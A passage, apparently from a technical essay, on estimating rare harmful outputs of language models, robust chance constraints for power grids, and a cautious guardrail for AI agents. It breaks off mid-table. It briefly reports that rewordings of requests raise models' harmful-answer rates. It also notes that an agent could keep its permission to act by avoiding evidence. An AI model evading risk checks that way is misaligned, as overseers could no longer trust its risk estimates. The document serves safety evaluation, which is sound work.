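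The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, but the researchers checked the worst rewordings with new samples from the original models. On a subset of 100 requests, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries for 31% of the worst rewordings, compared with 5% of the original requests. Meeting a limit for one wording of a request is therefore weak evidence that a model will meet it for another.

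A developer can instead estimate how risk varies across queries and forecast the worst case. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 99.9% of queries have a risk of at most 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 randomly chosen queries has a risk above 1%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to make forecasts of this kind for the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the method can forecast the risk of new wordings than that it can forecast the risk of new subjects.

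A sample of about 2,300 queries also provides almost no direct evidence about the worst query in a million. Jones and colleagues addressed this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They estimated how the highest risks grow as the number of queries increases and extrapolated to the scale of deployment. Because sampling enough answers to each query would have taken too much computation, they used the probability of particular harmful answers, written in advance, as a substitute for the total probability of harm. Importance sampling could instead estimate that total directly. The extrapolation would still assume that users send the same mix of queries as the test, and that the pattern among the highest risks continues beyond the data.

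### Multilevel splitting

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often a random input leads a model to choose a particular token. Their models always chose the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages, to the same task.

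Multilevel splitting needs a score s that rises as the event gets closer. If the event occurs when the score reaches τ, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ are intermediate levels, then

Pr(s ≥ τ) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

An event with probability 10^-6 can thus become six steps, each with a probability of 10%. With 1,000 samples per step, about 100 reach the next level, so 6,000 samples give an estimate with a standard error of roughly 23% of its value, if the errors at each step are independent. An ordinary sample of that size would almost certainly not contain the event.

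Parulekar and Liu work with the model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token. Their score measures how far the target token ranks above the best alternative, and it is negative when the target token ranks below.

1. The method starts with 2,000 internal states that come from ordinary inputs.
2. It sets the next level so that about 40% of the states reach it, and records the exact share.
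3. It discards the other states and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. It moves each state at random, rejecting any move that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out.
5. It repeats these steps until the score reaches zero, and multiplies the recorded shares.

Estimating a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds. Small biases compound over that many rounds, so if every share is 10% too low, the final estimate is about 11 times too low.

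The method works only if the score leads to every important way the event can happen. If the score measured rudeness, splitting would discard polite answers in the early rounds, including any that went on to give dangerous advice.

Parulekar and Liu also have to assume a distribution for the internal states. They fit a simple one to data from ordinary inputs and attribute some of their worst underestimates to its poor fit in the tails. The random moves can also reach internal states that no actual text would produce.

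They tested the method on token choices with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, in models with one, two or four layers. These models are tiny compared with the ones people use, but Wu and Hilton had been able to run each on about 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference values. Even in that many inputs, an event with probability 10^-9 would occur only about four times, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%.

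The importance-sampling methods in Wu and Hilton's study often estimated zero probability for the rarest tokens. Another of their methods, which recombines parts of observed internal states as if they were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

### Weighing underestimates against overestimates

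Whether splitting or the method that overestimates is better depends on what each error costs. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate can block a safe one or waste effort on a small risk. Parulekar and Liu argue that a measure of accuracy should make these costs explicit. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, their measure is essentially

p^(α−2) × ∫ₚ^p̂ (t − p) t^(−α) dt.

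The number α sets the balance between the two errors, and the factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error the same whether the true probability is 10^-5 or 10^-9. The table shows the penalties for tenfold errors.

| α | Cost of a tenfold overestimate | Cost of a tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

Setting α to 0 gives a version of squared error, which penalizes a tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate. For safety, underestimates should be penalized more. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α to 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. They also add a small constant to t in the last factor, so that an estimate of zero receives a high but finite penalty.

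The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting did better than the method that overestimates on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the method that overestimates did better.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) show in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that squared error can make estimates that are far too low look good. Relative to the true value, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared error of 81. By this measure, the token with the worst estimates of those they tested, which were widely scattered and mostly too low, showed the largest improvement over ordinary sampling. They therefore measure error in factors of ten from the true value, and report the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within.

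These measures help researchers choose a method, but under a threshold rule an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of ε. A method that usually overestimates will let fewer forbidden models through, but nobody can rely on this unless the method also tends to overestimate the probability of the harm in question.

### Verified tests down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues use a form of importance sampling that needs no examples of the rare event. They point out that Angell and colleagues' method uses examples of the target behaviour to build and tune the sampling model, and that such examples may be almost impossible to find when the behaviour is extremely rare. They instead train a sampling model with a separate score that only has to be related to the event. If the event is an AI agent deleting important data, for instance, the score could measure how likely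 the agent is to issue any delete command.

Training towards a score can make the sampling model concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the event. To limit this, the method penalises departures from the original model, and adjusts the penalty according to how uneven the observed weights are. Yang and colleagues explain the need for this balance with a formula for the variance of the estimate. If the true probability is μ, the sampling model produces the event with probability r, and there are N samples, then

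variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

D measures how much the two models differ in the relative frequencies of the ways of producing the event. It is zero if the sampling model makes every way more common by the same factor.

In the earlier example with two kinds of harmful answer, (1 − r)/r is about 1 and D/r is about 810,000. A researcher who sees only the open agreements would calculate D as zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot tell from the observed weights whether the sampling model has missed something, and that the penalty cannot recover event types that the score does not account for.

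Their tests are much better verified than earlier ones. Most of the 319 events are appearances of a particular token somewhere in a short text. Counting appearances of a token with a probability of 10^-9 would require about 10^11 texts for a standard error of 10%. The model computes a probability for every token at every step, so the researchers instead added up the target token's probabilities along each text, stopping if it appeared. Every text contributes to this estimate, even if the token never appears. About a million texts gave a reference value of 3.97 × 10^-9 for one token, with a standard error of 0.74%.

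The researchers used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. For tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the new method needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the sampling model took another 38,400 texts for each token, but the method still used less than 1/800 of the computing time on average.

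The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the method cut total computing time by at most a factor of about 11, and for the more common combinations, training took more computing time than the method saved. Errors also grew when the score did not match the event closely. The results show that the method can work at probabilities of one in a billion when a good score is available, but it was not tested on real harms, for which nobody has reference values this precise.

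Yang and colleagues also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly modifies parts of a text, guided by a score. The method gave good estimates for two fairly common tokens. It never found the three tokens whose probabilities were below about 10^-5, so its estimate for each was zero. A standard check for whether such a search has run long enough did not reveal the problem.

### An upper confidence bound in place of an estimate

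A threshold rule can avoid treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety by comparing ε with an upper confidence bound on the probability instead of the estimate. The table shows how the two comparisons differ for ordinary tests with a limit of 10^-4.

| Harmful answers | Answers tested | Estimate | 95% upper bound | Passes on the estimate? | Passes on the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 6.0 × 10^-3 | Yes | No |
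| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 3.0 × 10^-4 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 30,000 | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 1.6 × 10^-4 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 | just under 10^-4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 9.5 × 10^-5 | Yes | Yes |

The developer must choose the number of answers in advance, because testing until the bound looks good enough selects a favourable result. The same problem arises when a developer modifies a failed model and tests it again. A model whose risk is just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing once, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such models passes. If the developer plans for up to 20 attempts, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them leaves 0.25% for each. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, each attempt then needs 6/ε clean answers, or 60,000 for a limit of 10^-4, which is only twice as many as a single planned attempt would need.

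Importance sampling cannot provide such a bound with fewer samples without an assumption about which answers are harmful. Suppose all possible answers are divided into 10,000 groups, each of which the original model produces with probability 10^-4. The sampling model's probabilities for these groups also add up to 1, so it must produce at least one group with probability 10^-4 or less. If the harmful answers are exactly that group, sampling from this model is no more likely to find them than ordinary testing is. Importance sampling needs fewer samples only because it uses knowledge of which answers are likely to be harmful, and a confidence interval computed only from the observed weights does not account for the chance that this knowledge is incomplete.

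Importance sampling can show that a model exceeds a limit much more easily than it can show that the model meets one. The estimate is never negative and on average does not exceed the true risk, so the chance that it is 20 or more times the true risk is at most 5%. This holds even if the sampling model misses some kinds of harm. An estimate above 0.002 is therefore strong evidence that a model exceeds a limit of 10^-4, as long as the researcher fixed the sampling model before drawing the final sample. An estimate of 10^-6 is weaker evidence that the model meets the limit.

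A developer could first use importance sampling to look for violations, then run the long ordinary test only on models in which it finds none. The ordinary test is practical for a limit of 10^-4, but a limit of 10^-9 would require about three billion answers without a violation. A developer who claims to meet that limit after a shorter test is relying on an assumption about which harms are possible, and the rule should require them to state and defend that assumption.

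## Power grids with uncertain wind: constraints that hold for every plausible distribution

A grid operator decides how much each power station will generate before knowing exactly how hard the wind will blow. If the wind farms produce more or less than forecast, the power flowing through each transmission line changes. The operator can limit the probability of overloading a line, but computing that probability requires assuming a distribution for the forecast errors. Distributionally robust methods require the limit to hold for every distribution in a set, rather than for a single assumed one.

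### The safety margin when errors are normal

Operators typically reset their generators every 15 minutes to an hour, choosing the cheapest outputs that meet expected demand without exceeding the rating of any line. Between resets, some generators automatically raise or lower their output to balance changes in demand and wind. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) examines a standard schedule, calculated using only the wind forecast, on a test grid with 118 connection points where wind met 5% of demand. The schedule kept every line within its rating if the wind matched the forecast, but when the wind varied, five lines exceeded their ratings at least 8% of the time.

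An overloaded line does not fail immediately. It heats up and sags, and after some minutes it may touch a tree or short-circuit and go out of service. Short overloads are therefore tolerable if they are rare, which suits a chance constraint. If f is the flow on a line and f_max its rating, the constraint is

Pr(f > f_max) ≤ ε.

Bienstock and colleagues apply it separately to each line and each direction of flow, and turn it into a safety margin.

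1. In the simplified model of power flow that they use, the flow on each line is a linear function of the forecast errors at the wind farms.
2. They assume that these errors are independent and normally distributed, so the flow is also normal, with some mean m and standard deviation σ.
3. A normal quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations with a known probability, which is 1% for z = 2.33.
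4. The constraint therefore holds exactly when m + zσ ≤ f_max.

Suppose a line is rated at 1,000 megawatts (MW) and wind errors give its flow a standard deviation of 40 MW. With a 1% limit on the probability of overload, the margin is 2.33 × 40, or 93 MW, so the operator may plan an average flow of up to 907 MW.

The operator can also reduce σ by choosing which generators respond to the wind. If a generator next to a wind farm cuts its output whenever the farm produces too much, the surplus never reaches the line. Bienstock and colleagues' method chooses the planned outputs and the responses together. It solved a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 connection points in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

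### Tests with the wrong distribution

Wind errors are only approximately normal, so Bienstock and colleagues tested their schedules on errors from other distributions. They used a 2,866-line model of the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the US Pacific Northwest and a margin of two standard deviations, which corresponds to a limit of 2.27%. They drew 10,000 samples from each alternative distribution and recorded the highest overload probability on any line.

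The worst result was 4.57%, about twice the limit, for a strongly skewed Weibull distribution. The Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, gave 2.97%. Student's t distribution has even fatter tails but gave only 1.65%, which surprised the researchers. They had given it the same standard deviation as the normal distribution, and when a few extreme errors account for much of the standard deviation, moderately large errors are rarer.

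These results are reassuring for a limit of about 2%, but they don't carry over to stricter limits. If a line's flow depends on one wind farm with Laplace errors, a margin of two standard deviations gives an overload probability of 3.0%, compared with 2.3% for normal errors. With a margin of four standard deviations, the probability is 0.17%, about 55 times the 0.003% for normal errors.

Using the wrong parameters raised the overload risk more than assuming the wrong distribution shape. The highest overload probability rose to just under 6% when the standard deviations were 25% too low, and to 15% when the forecast means were off by 25%. In this test, each farm's standard deviation was 30% of its mean output, so a 25% error in the mean is about 0.83 standard deviations. For a line that depends on one farm, that error cuts the margin from 2 standard deviations to 1.17 and raises the risk to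 about 12%. If the forecasts for several farms are wrong in the same direction, their errors add up, while independent errors partly cancel.

The independence assumption matters for the same reason. Bienstock and colleagues argue that over 15 minutes, wind fluctuations at farms more than 10 kilometres apart are unrelated. Suppose the 40 MW standard deviation in the earlier example comes from four farms whose errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of 20 MW. If a weather front made all four errors move together, the combined standard deviation would be 80 MW, and with the 93 MW margin, overloads would occur 12% of the time instead of 1%.

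### The distributionally robust chance constraint

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the worst violation probability over an ambiguity set 𝒫 to be within the limit:

max over P in 𝒫 of Pr_P(f > f_max) ≤ ε.

Pr_P is the probability of an overload if the forecast errors follow the distribution P. As long as the true distribution is in 𝒫, the true risk p(a) is at most ε, and the operator does not need to know which member it is.

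This also removes the selection effect described at the beginning. Whether the true distribution is in 𝒫 does not depend on which schedule the operator picks. If it is, the guarantee holds for every permitted schedule, no matter how many the operator searches through.

Bienstock and colleagues already use a modest ambiguity set, in which the errors are normal but their means and variances can vary within a certain range. If the mean flow in the example could be 10 MW higher than predicted and the standard deviation could be as high as 50 MW, the margin would be 10 + 2.33 × 50, or about 126 MW. Other sets do not assume normal errors.

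### When only the mean and variance are known

Suppose the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation of the flow. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case.

1. Let X be the flow minus its mean, so that X has mean zero and variance σ². We want a bound on the probability that X is at least kσ.
2. Take any positive number c. Whenever X ≥ kσ, it is also true that (X + c)² ≥ (kσ + c)².
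3. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. The mean of (X + c)² is σ² + c², so

   Pr(X ≥ kσ) ≤ (σ² + c²) / (kσ + c)².

4. The right-hand side is smallest when c = σ/k, which gives

   Pr(X ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

Setting this bound equal to ε gives a margin of k = √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. For ε = 1%, k is 9.95, compared with 2.33 for normal errors. In the example, the margin grows from 93 MW to 398 MW, so the maximum planned flow falls from 907 MW to 602 MW.

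No smaller margin works for every distribution in the set. With a margin of nine standard deviations, for instance, the flow could be just over nine standard deviations above its mean 1.2% of the time and slightly below its mean the rest of the time. This distribution has the right mean and variance but breaks the 1% limit.

Real forecast errors are unlikely to look like that. Their distribution usually has one peak and falls steadily on either side. For distributions with one peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9 for margins above about 1.3 standard deviations. The margin is then √(4/(9ε) − 1), or about 6.6 standard deviations for a 1% limit.

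| Risk limit ε | Normal errors | One peak | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 6.59 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 66.7 | 100 |

The table gives each margin in standard deviations. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.01% increases the margin relatively little if the errors are normal, but multiplies the other two margins by about ten. A rule for very rare harms therefore depends far more on the assumed shape of the distribution than a rule for common ones does.

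Even the last column assumes that the mean and variance are correct. If the true standard deviation is 25% higher than the operator's estimate, a margin of 9.95 estimated standard deviations is only 7.96 true standard deviations, and the worst-case risk is about 1.6%.

### Total variation

An operator can also start with a nominal distribution, such as a normal one fitted to past forecast errors, and include every distribution that is close enough to it. The choice of distance determines which kinds of error in the nominal distribution the constraint covers.

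The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the set contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the nominal one, the probability of an overload can be at most ρ higher than its nominal value. For any schedule under which an overload is possible at all, some distribution in the set reaches this maximum (or 100%, if that is lower). The robust constraint is therefore

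nominal risk ≤ ε − ρ.

With a limit ε of 1% and a radius ρ of 0.5%, the nominal risk must be at most 0.5%, and for normal errors the margin grows only from 93 MW to 103 MW. But if ρ equals ε, the nominal risk must be zero, which no margin achieves when the nominal distribution is normal. If ρ is larger than ε, a schedule satisfies the constraint only if it can never overload a line.

Many harmless changes need a radius larger than that. If every forecast error in the example is 4 MW higher, a tenth of a standard deviation, the total-variation distance is about 4%. The actual risk rises only from 1% to 1.3%, but no ambiguity set that includes this change can support a 1% limit.

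Total variation also works badly if the nominal distribution is the list of past errors, each with equal probability. That distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of exact values, and any continuous distribution gives that set probability zero. The total variation distance between the two is therefore always 1, however many past errors there are.

### Wasserstein sets

Wasserstein distances avoid this problem by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The type-1 distance is the smallest possible average distance moved. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the greatest distance that any part has to move. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a given radius of the nominal one.

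Suppose an operator has chosen a schedule, and the nominal distribution gives equal weight to 1,000 past forecast errors. Each error would have left the line some megawatts below its rating. To check whether any distribution in a type-1 ball breaks a 1% limit, the operator takes the ten errors that came closest to an overload, adds up the megawatts by which each would have to grow to cause one, and divides the sum by 1,000. The result is the average movement needed to reach the limit. The schedule satisfies the robust constraint if this average is at least the radius θ.

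A small radius can therefore require a large margin. With a radius of 0.5 MW, the gaps for the ten closest errors must average 50 MW, because the worst distribution concentrates all the movement on those errors. In general, the average gap must be θ/ε. With the same radius and a limit of 0.1%, only the closest error counts, and its gap must be 500 MW.

With the ∞-Wasserstein distance, every error can grow by up to the radius β. An overload under some distribution in the ball can then occur only where the nominal flow was no more than β below the rating. The operator can therefore enlarge the failure region by β and apply the ordinary constraint to the nominal distribution. In the example, a radius of 20 MW means treating any flow above 980 MW as an overload, so the margin is 93 + 20 = 113 MW.

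The next table compares the sets on two possible changes to the example's normal forecast errors. Each entry gives the radius needed to include the change and the resulting margin with a 1% limit.

| Change | Total variation | Type-1 Wasserstein | ∞-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error is 4 MW higher | 4%: no margin is enough | 4 MW: 507 MW | 4 MW: 97 MW |
| One error in 1,000 is 300 MW higher | 0.1%: 95 MW | 0.3 MW: 136 MW | 300 MW: 393 MW |

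If the operator knew the exact change, margins of 97 MW and 95 MW would be enough. The ∞-Wasserstein set is ideal for a small change in every error but requires a much larger margin than necessary for a large change in a few, while the reverse is true of the total variation set. The type-1 set can handle both but requires a large margin for a small change in every error. The operator therefore needs a view about how the forecasts are likely to fail before choosing a distance.

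### Radii from data and a test under four shifts

In *Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs*, Yang, Jiang and Lyu (2026) study decisions that depend on information available in advance, such as a forecast. A schedule can meet a limit on average and still be unsafe on stormy days, so they apply the limit to situations similar to the present one. Their type-1 ball contains joint distributions of the situation and the outcome, and data can help to set its radius. The limit must hold for each of these distributions that gives similar situations at least a minimum probability.

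They prove that two conditions are enough to keep the risk in similar situations within the limit. If the true distribution is in the ball with 95% confidence, and the true probability of a similar situation is above the minimum with 99% confidence, then the risk is within the limit with at least 94% confidence. This holds even if the planner used the same data to choose the decision.

The second condition is easy to meet. If 20% of 1,000 past records come from similar situations, a standard formula shows with 99% confidence that the true share is at least about 15%. With 100 records, that minimum falls to about 5%. For the first condition, planners can use bounds that rely on assumptions about the tails of the distribution, or choose the radius by resampling or validation.

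Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated deliveries from factories to distribution centres instead of a grid. The planner chooses shipments before knowing demand, and a violation occurs if any centre's demand equals or exceeds what it receives. The limit on the violation rate was 10%. The table shows average violation rates in similar situations for 10 factories, 50 centres and 100 past records.

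| Demand forecast | Past data, forecast ignored | Past data from similar situations | Robust, forecast ignored | Robust, forecast used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Central | 15.4% | 86.8% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| High | 48.7% | 88.5% | 9.4% | 21.3% |

Using only past data from similar situations failed badly because each experiment had only 2 to 18 such situations. Both robust methods did far better. The robust plan that ignored the forecast cost 21% more than the plan in the first column, and the one that used it cost 8% to 13% more.

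When demand was high, the robust method that used the forecast had twice the permitted violation rate even before the researchers changed the conditions. With 15 factories, 100 centres and 50 records, the rate was 45.5%. By the theorem, a plan can exceed the limit only if one of the two conditions fails. Since the minimum probability came from a 99% bound, the radius was almost certainly too small in many of these cases.

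Yang and colleagues then kept the plans fixed and changed the simulation in four ways. They raised demand by 5% to 20%, made it up to 50% more volatile, and changed how strongly demand at different centres was related and how often different situations occurred. Higher demand and higher volatility increased violations for every method, while changing the mix of situations had a smaller effect. The robust plan that ignored the forecast had the lowest average violation rate throughout, and the robust plan that used the forecast remained much more reliable than its non-robust counterpart.

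Stronger correlation between the centres reduced violations because simultaneous shortages count as one violation, however many centres run short. On a power line that carries the combined output of several wind farms, correlation increases violations, as in the earlier example. Whether correlation is dangerous therefore depends on whether the errors add up on one line or fall on separate ones.

### A safety filter that samples only the nominal distribution

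Checking every distribution in a Wasserstein ball can take too long for a machine that must act within a fraction of a second. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, avoid this check by enlarging the failure region. They built a safety filter for vehicles that have two controllers, one designed for performance and a cautious backup. At each step, the filter decides how long the vehicle can use the performance controller before switching to the backup.

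1. The filter considers several possible switching times, and simulates many journeys for each one with disturbances drawn only from the nominal distribution.
2. It counts a journey as a failure if the vehicle enters the unsafe region or comes within a buffer around it. The buffer is the radius β multiplied by L, a bound on how much a change in the disturbances can affect the vehicle's distance from danger.
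3. It computes an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, and makes the bound stricter to allow for the number of switching times it has tried.
4. It picks the latest switching time whose bound is within the limit.

Suppose the total risk limit is 10%, the backup controller has a 5% chance of eventually failing, and the filter compares 50 switching times by running 1,000 simulations of each. For 90% confidence in the chosen time, at most 33 of its 1,000 simulations may count as failures.

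In a simulation of a vehicle avoiding obstacles, the filter kept the vehicle safe for 24 of 25 starting points. Four other methods succeeded in 4% to 28% of cases, although for two of them, finding no solution also counted as a failure. On a simulated racing track with disturbances based on recorded driving data, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 76% to 92%.

The obstacle test shows that the method works when the radius is right, but not that the right radius can be found. Cherenson and colleagues created the nominal distribution by moving each true disturbance by exactly β, which guaranteed that the true distribution was in the ball. In their proof they assume that β is known, and they suggest that users who do not know it treat it as a setting that balances safety against performance.

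The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, so it weakens over a long series of decisions. Cherenson and colleagues note that tightening the limits over time would fix this but make the filter more cautious. In their results, the filter was already so cautious at a 1% risk limit that the vehicle used its backup controller the whole time and never reached its goal.

### Whether the margins are worth their cost

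Robust margins may waste too much capacity to be practical. In one test by Bienstock and colleagues, no schedule satisfied a 2% limit once wind supplied more than 30% of the power, even when errors were assumed to be normal. Margins several times larger would rule out every schedule at much lower levels of wind. If the errors really are normal, a margin of 9.95 standard deviations reduces the overload probability to about 10^-23, which is far more cautious than a 1% limit requires.

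The best reply is to restrict the ambiguity set with justified assumptions. Assuming that the distribution has one peak reduces the margin from 9.95 to 6.6 standard deviations, and assuming that it is also symmetric reduces the margin to 4.7. Physical capacity also limits the errors, since a 300 MW farm with a forecast of 200 MW can exceed its forecast by at most 100 MW. Bienstock and colleagues also limit how many forecasts can be badly wrong at once. If each of ten farms' forecasts can be off by up to 10 MW, they can assume that the errors total at most 30 MW instead of 100 MW. Each of these assumptions makes the constraint cheaper to meet but can be wrong, and a storm that affects every farm would violate the last one.

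The cost of a margin also has to be compared with the cost of operating without one. Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, trained simple decision rules to switch generators on and off and to assign staff to shifts, using a Wasserstein set to protect against changed conditions. The robust rules were more conservative when test conditions matched the training data, but when conditions changed, they reduced unmet demand and cut total costs by up to 76.5% compared with rules trained to copy past optimal decisions. Some of that saving may come from the different training method rather than from robustness.

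The objection that the radius is a guess is harder to answer. Yang and colleagues found that, with 100 records and high demand, increasing the radius from 0.010 to 0.015 cut violations from 18.2% to 8.0% and raised costs by 8%. With only 50 records, even a radius of 0.020 left a violation rate of 12.5%. Someone who chose 0.010 to keep costs down would have had almost twice the permitted violations, despite the constraint's formal worst-case guarantee.

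Methods that set the radius from data handle sampling error well, which shrinks as records accumulate. They assume that past and future records come from the same distribution, so they don't determine how much to add to the radius for distribution shift. An operator who believes that next month's distribution will be within some distance of the past one can add that distance to cover the shift, but past data cannot prove the belief.

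An operator might measure how much the distribution of forecast errors changed from each month to the next over the past five years, and use the largest of those 60 changes as the radius of the set of plausible distributions. If the 60 changes and the next one are exchangeable, there is a 1 in 61 chance, or 1.6%, that the next change is the largest so far and takes the true distribution outside the set. The new distribution may not overload a line, but the chance that the guarantee fails to apply is higher than the 1% risk limit it was meant to enforce. A new type of turbine or an unprecedented weather pattern would also undermine the assumption that the changes are exchangeable.

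## A guardrail for AI agents that heeds the most cautious credible theory

A grid operator can measure how much forecast errors changed in the past and use this to choose an ambiguity set. Designers of an AI agent that does many kinds of work have no single quantity like this to measure. They could instead list rival theories of how the world works, discard those the evidence has made implausible, and block any proposed action whose estimated risk exceeds the limit under at least one of the rest. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail of this kind, which applies the older idea of imprecise probability.

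### Upper and lower probabilities

In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley set out in detail the theory of imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability function with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. A cautious threshold rule permits an action a only if

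max over P in the set of P(harm | a) ≤ ε.

Lower and upper probabilities can also describe bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and an agent's probabilities for the event range from 2% to 5%. The agent can buy the ticket for up to 2 cents, or sell it for at least 5 cents, without expecting a loss under any function in the set. It has no reason to buy or sell at prices in between.

The test has the same form as a robust chance constraint, and both need the assumption that the true distribution is in the set. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states this assumption for these sets.

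Suppose an agent proposes to delete old files from a company's computers, and the limit is 1%. On one theory, the company's backups work and the deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying something important. On the other, the backups have failed and the chance is 5%. The evidence makes the first theory 90% likely and the second 10% likely. The average risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

which passes. The upper probability is 5%, which fails.

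If the weights are calibrated, about 0.59% of many unrelated decisions like this one will cause harm, so averaging keeps the overall rate within the limit. But the agent may delete files on 10,000 computers that share one backup system. Based on the average, the expected number of losses is 59, but it is 10 if the backups work and 500 if they don't.

### Dilation

New evidence normally narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also cause dilation, in which the range widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

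Suppose a software update is known to break 0.8% of computers. Half of the computers have an old chip and half have a new one, but nobody recorded which kind broke. The rate for each kind could be anything from 0% to 1.6%, as long as the two rates average 0.8%. Before the agent checks which chip a computer has, every function in the set gives a risk of 0.8%, and the update passes a 1% limit. Whichever chip the agent finds, the upper probability rises to 1.6% and the update no longer passes.

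The agent can therefore keep its permission to act only by not looking. The shooter with binoculars had a similar incentive not to look, but only because she might learn that the skier was innocent, whereas the agent would lose its permission whichever answer it found.

A defender of imprecise probabilities can reply that the agent was ignorant all along. The 0.8% figure described a mixed group, and one half of that group may have twice the average risk. If the limit applies to each action, that possibility is relevant to the agent's decision.

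The reply is less convincing if the agent learns only whether the computer's serial number is odd or even. That would also widen the range if the set contained a function for every possible link between serial numbers and failures. The usual remedy is to include only functions that treat serial numbers and failures as independent, so that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. But someone has to judge which facts are irrelevant, and a mistake could exclude the functions that reflect a real danger.

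### The charge of paralysis

A more practical objection is that a cautious agent may never be allowed to do anything. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the risk of a new action. Each function in its set treats its starting opinion as two imaginary trials, which may contain anywhere from zero to two harms. After n real trials with k harms, the probabilities range from

k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2).

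With no trials, the range is 0% to 100%. After 198 harmless trials, the upper probability is 2/200, so the action meets a 1% limit. But the rule forbids the agent from running even the first trial, so the evidence has to come from simulations, human operators or other records. If the functions could start with any number of imaginary trials, no amount of evidence would be enough to meet the limit.

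Every option, including doing nothing, may also exceed the limit. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents that rank actions by their lowest expected result across a set of models. Such an agent can always choose the action with the best worst case, but that action may still be very dangerous. Designers who keep a fixed limit need a safe default action for when every option exceeds it.

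### Why averaging over theories can understate the risk

In Bengio and colleagues' framework, each theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and a probability of harm to every action in every situation. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory. As data arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to compute the theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability the theory assigned to the data.

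The obvious way to estimate an action's risk is to average the estimates from each theory, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. Suppose the committee has ten members. If the right one puts the risk at 30% and the other nine put it at 0.1%, the average is 3.1%. Under a 5% limit, the committee would allow an action with six times the permitted risk.

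Using the highest estimate on the committee avoids this, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the right member's. But real theories are not equally credible, and someone can always invent a theory on which a harmless action is disastrous. The guardrail therefore needs a way to ignore theories that the evidence has made implausible.

### Building the set of credible theories

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from highest posterior to lowest. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it, where α is a credibility cut-off between 0 and 1.

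| Theory | Posterior | Risk of the action | Highest α that keeps the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
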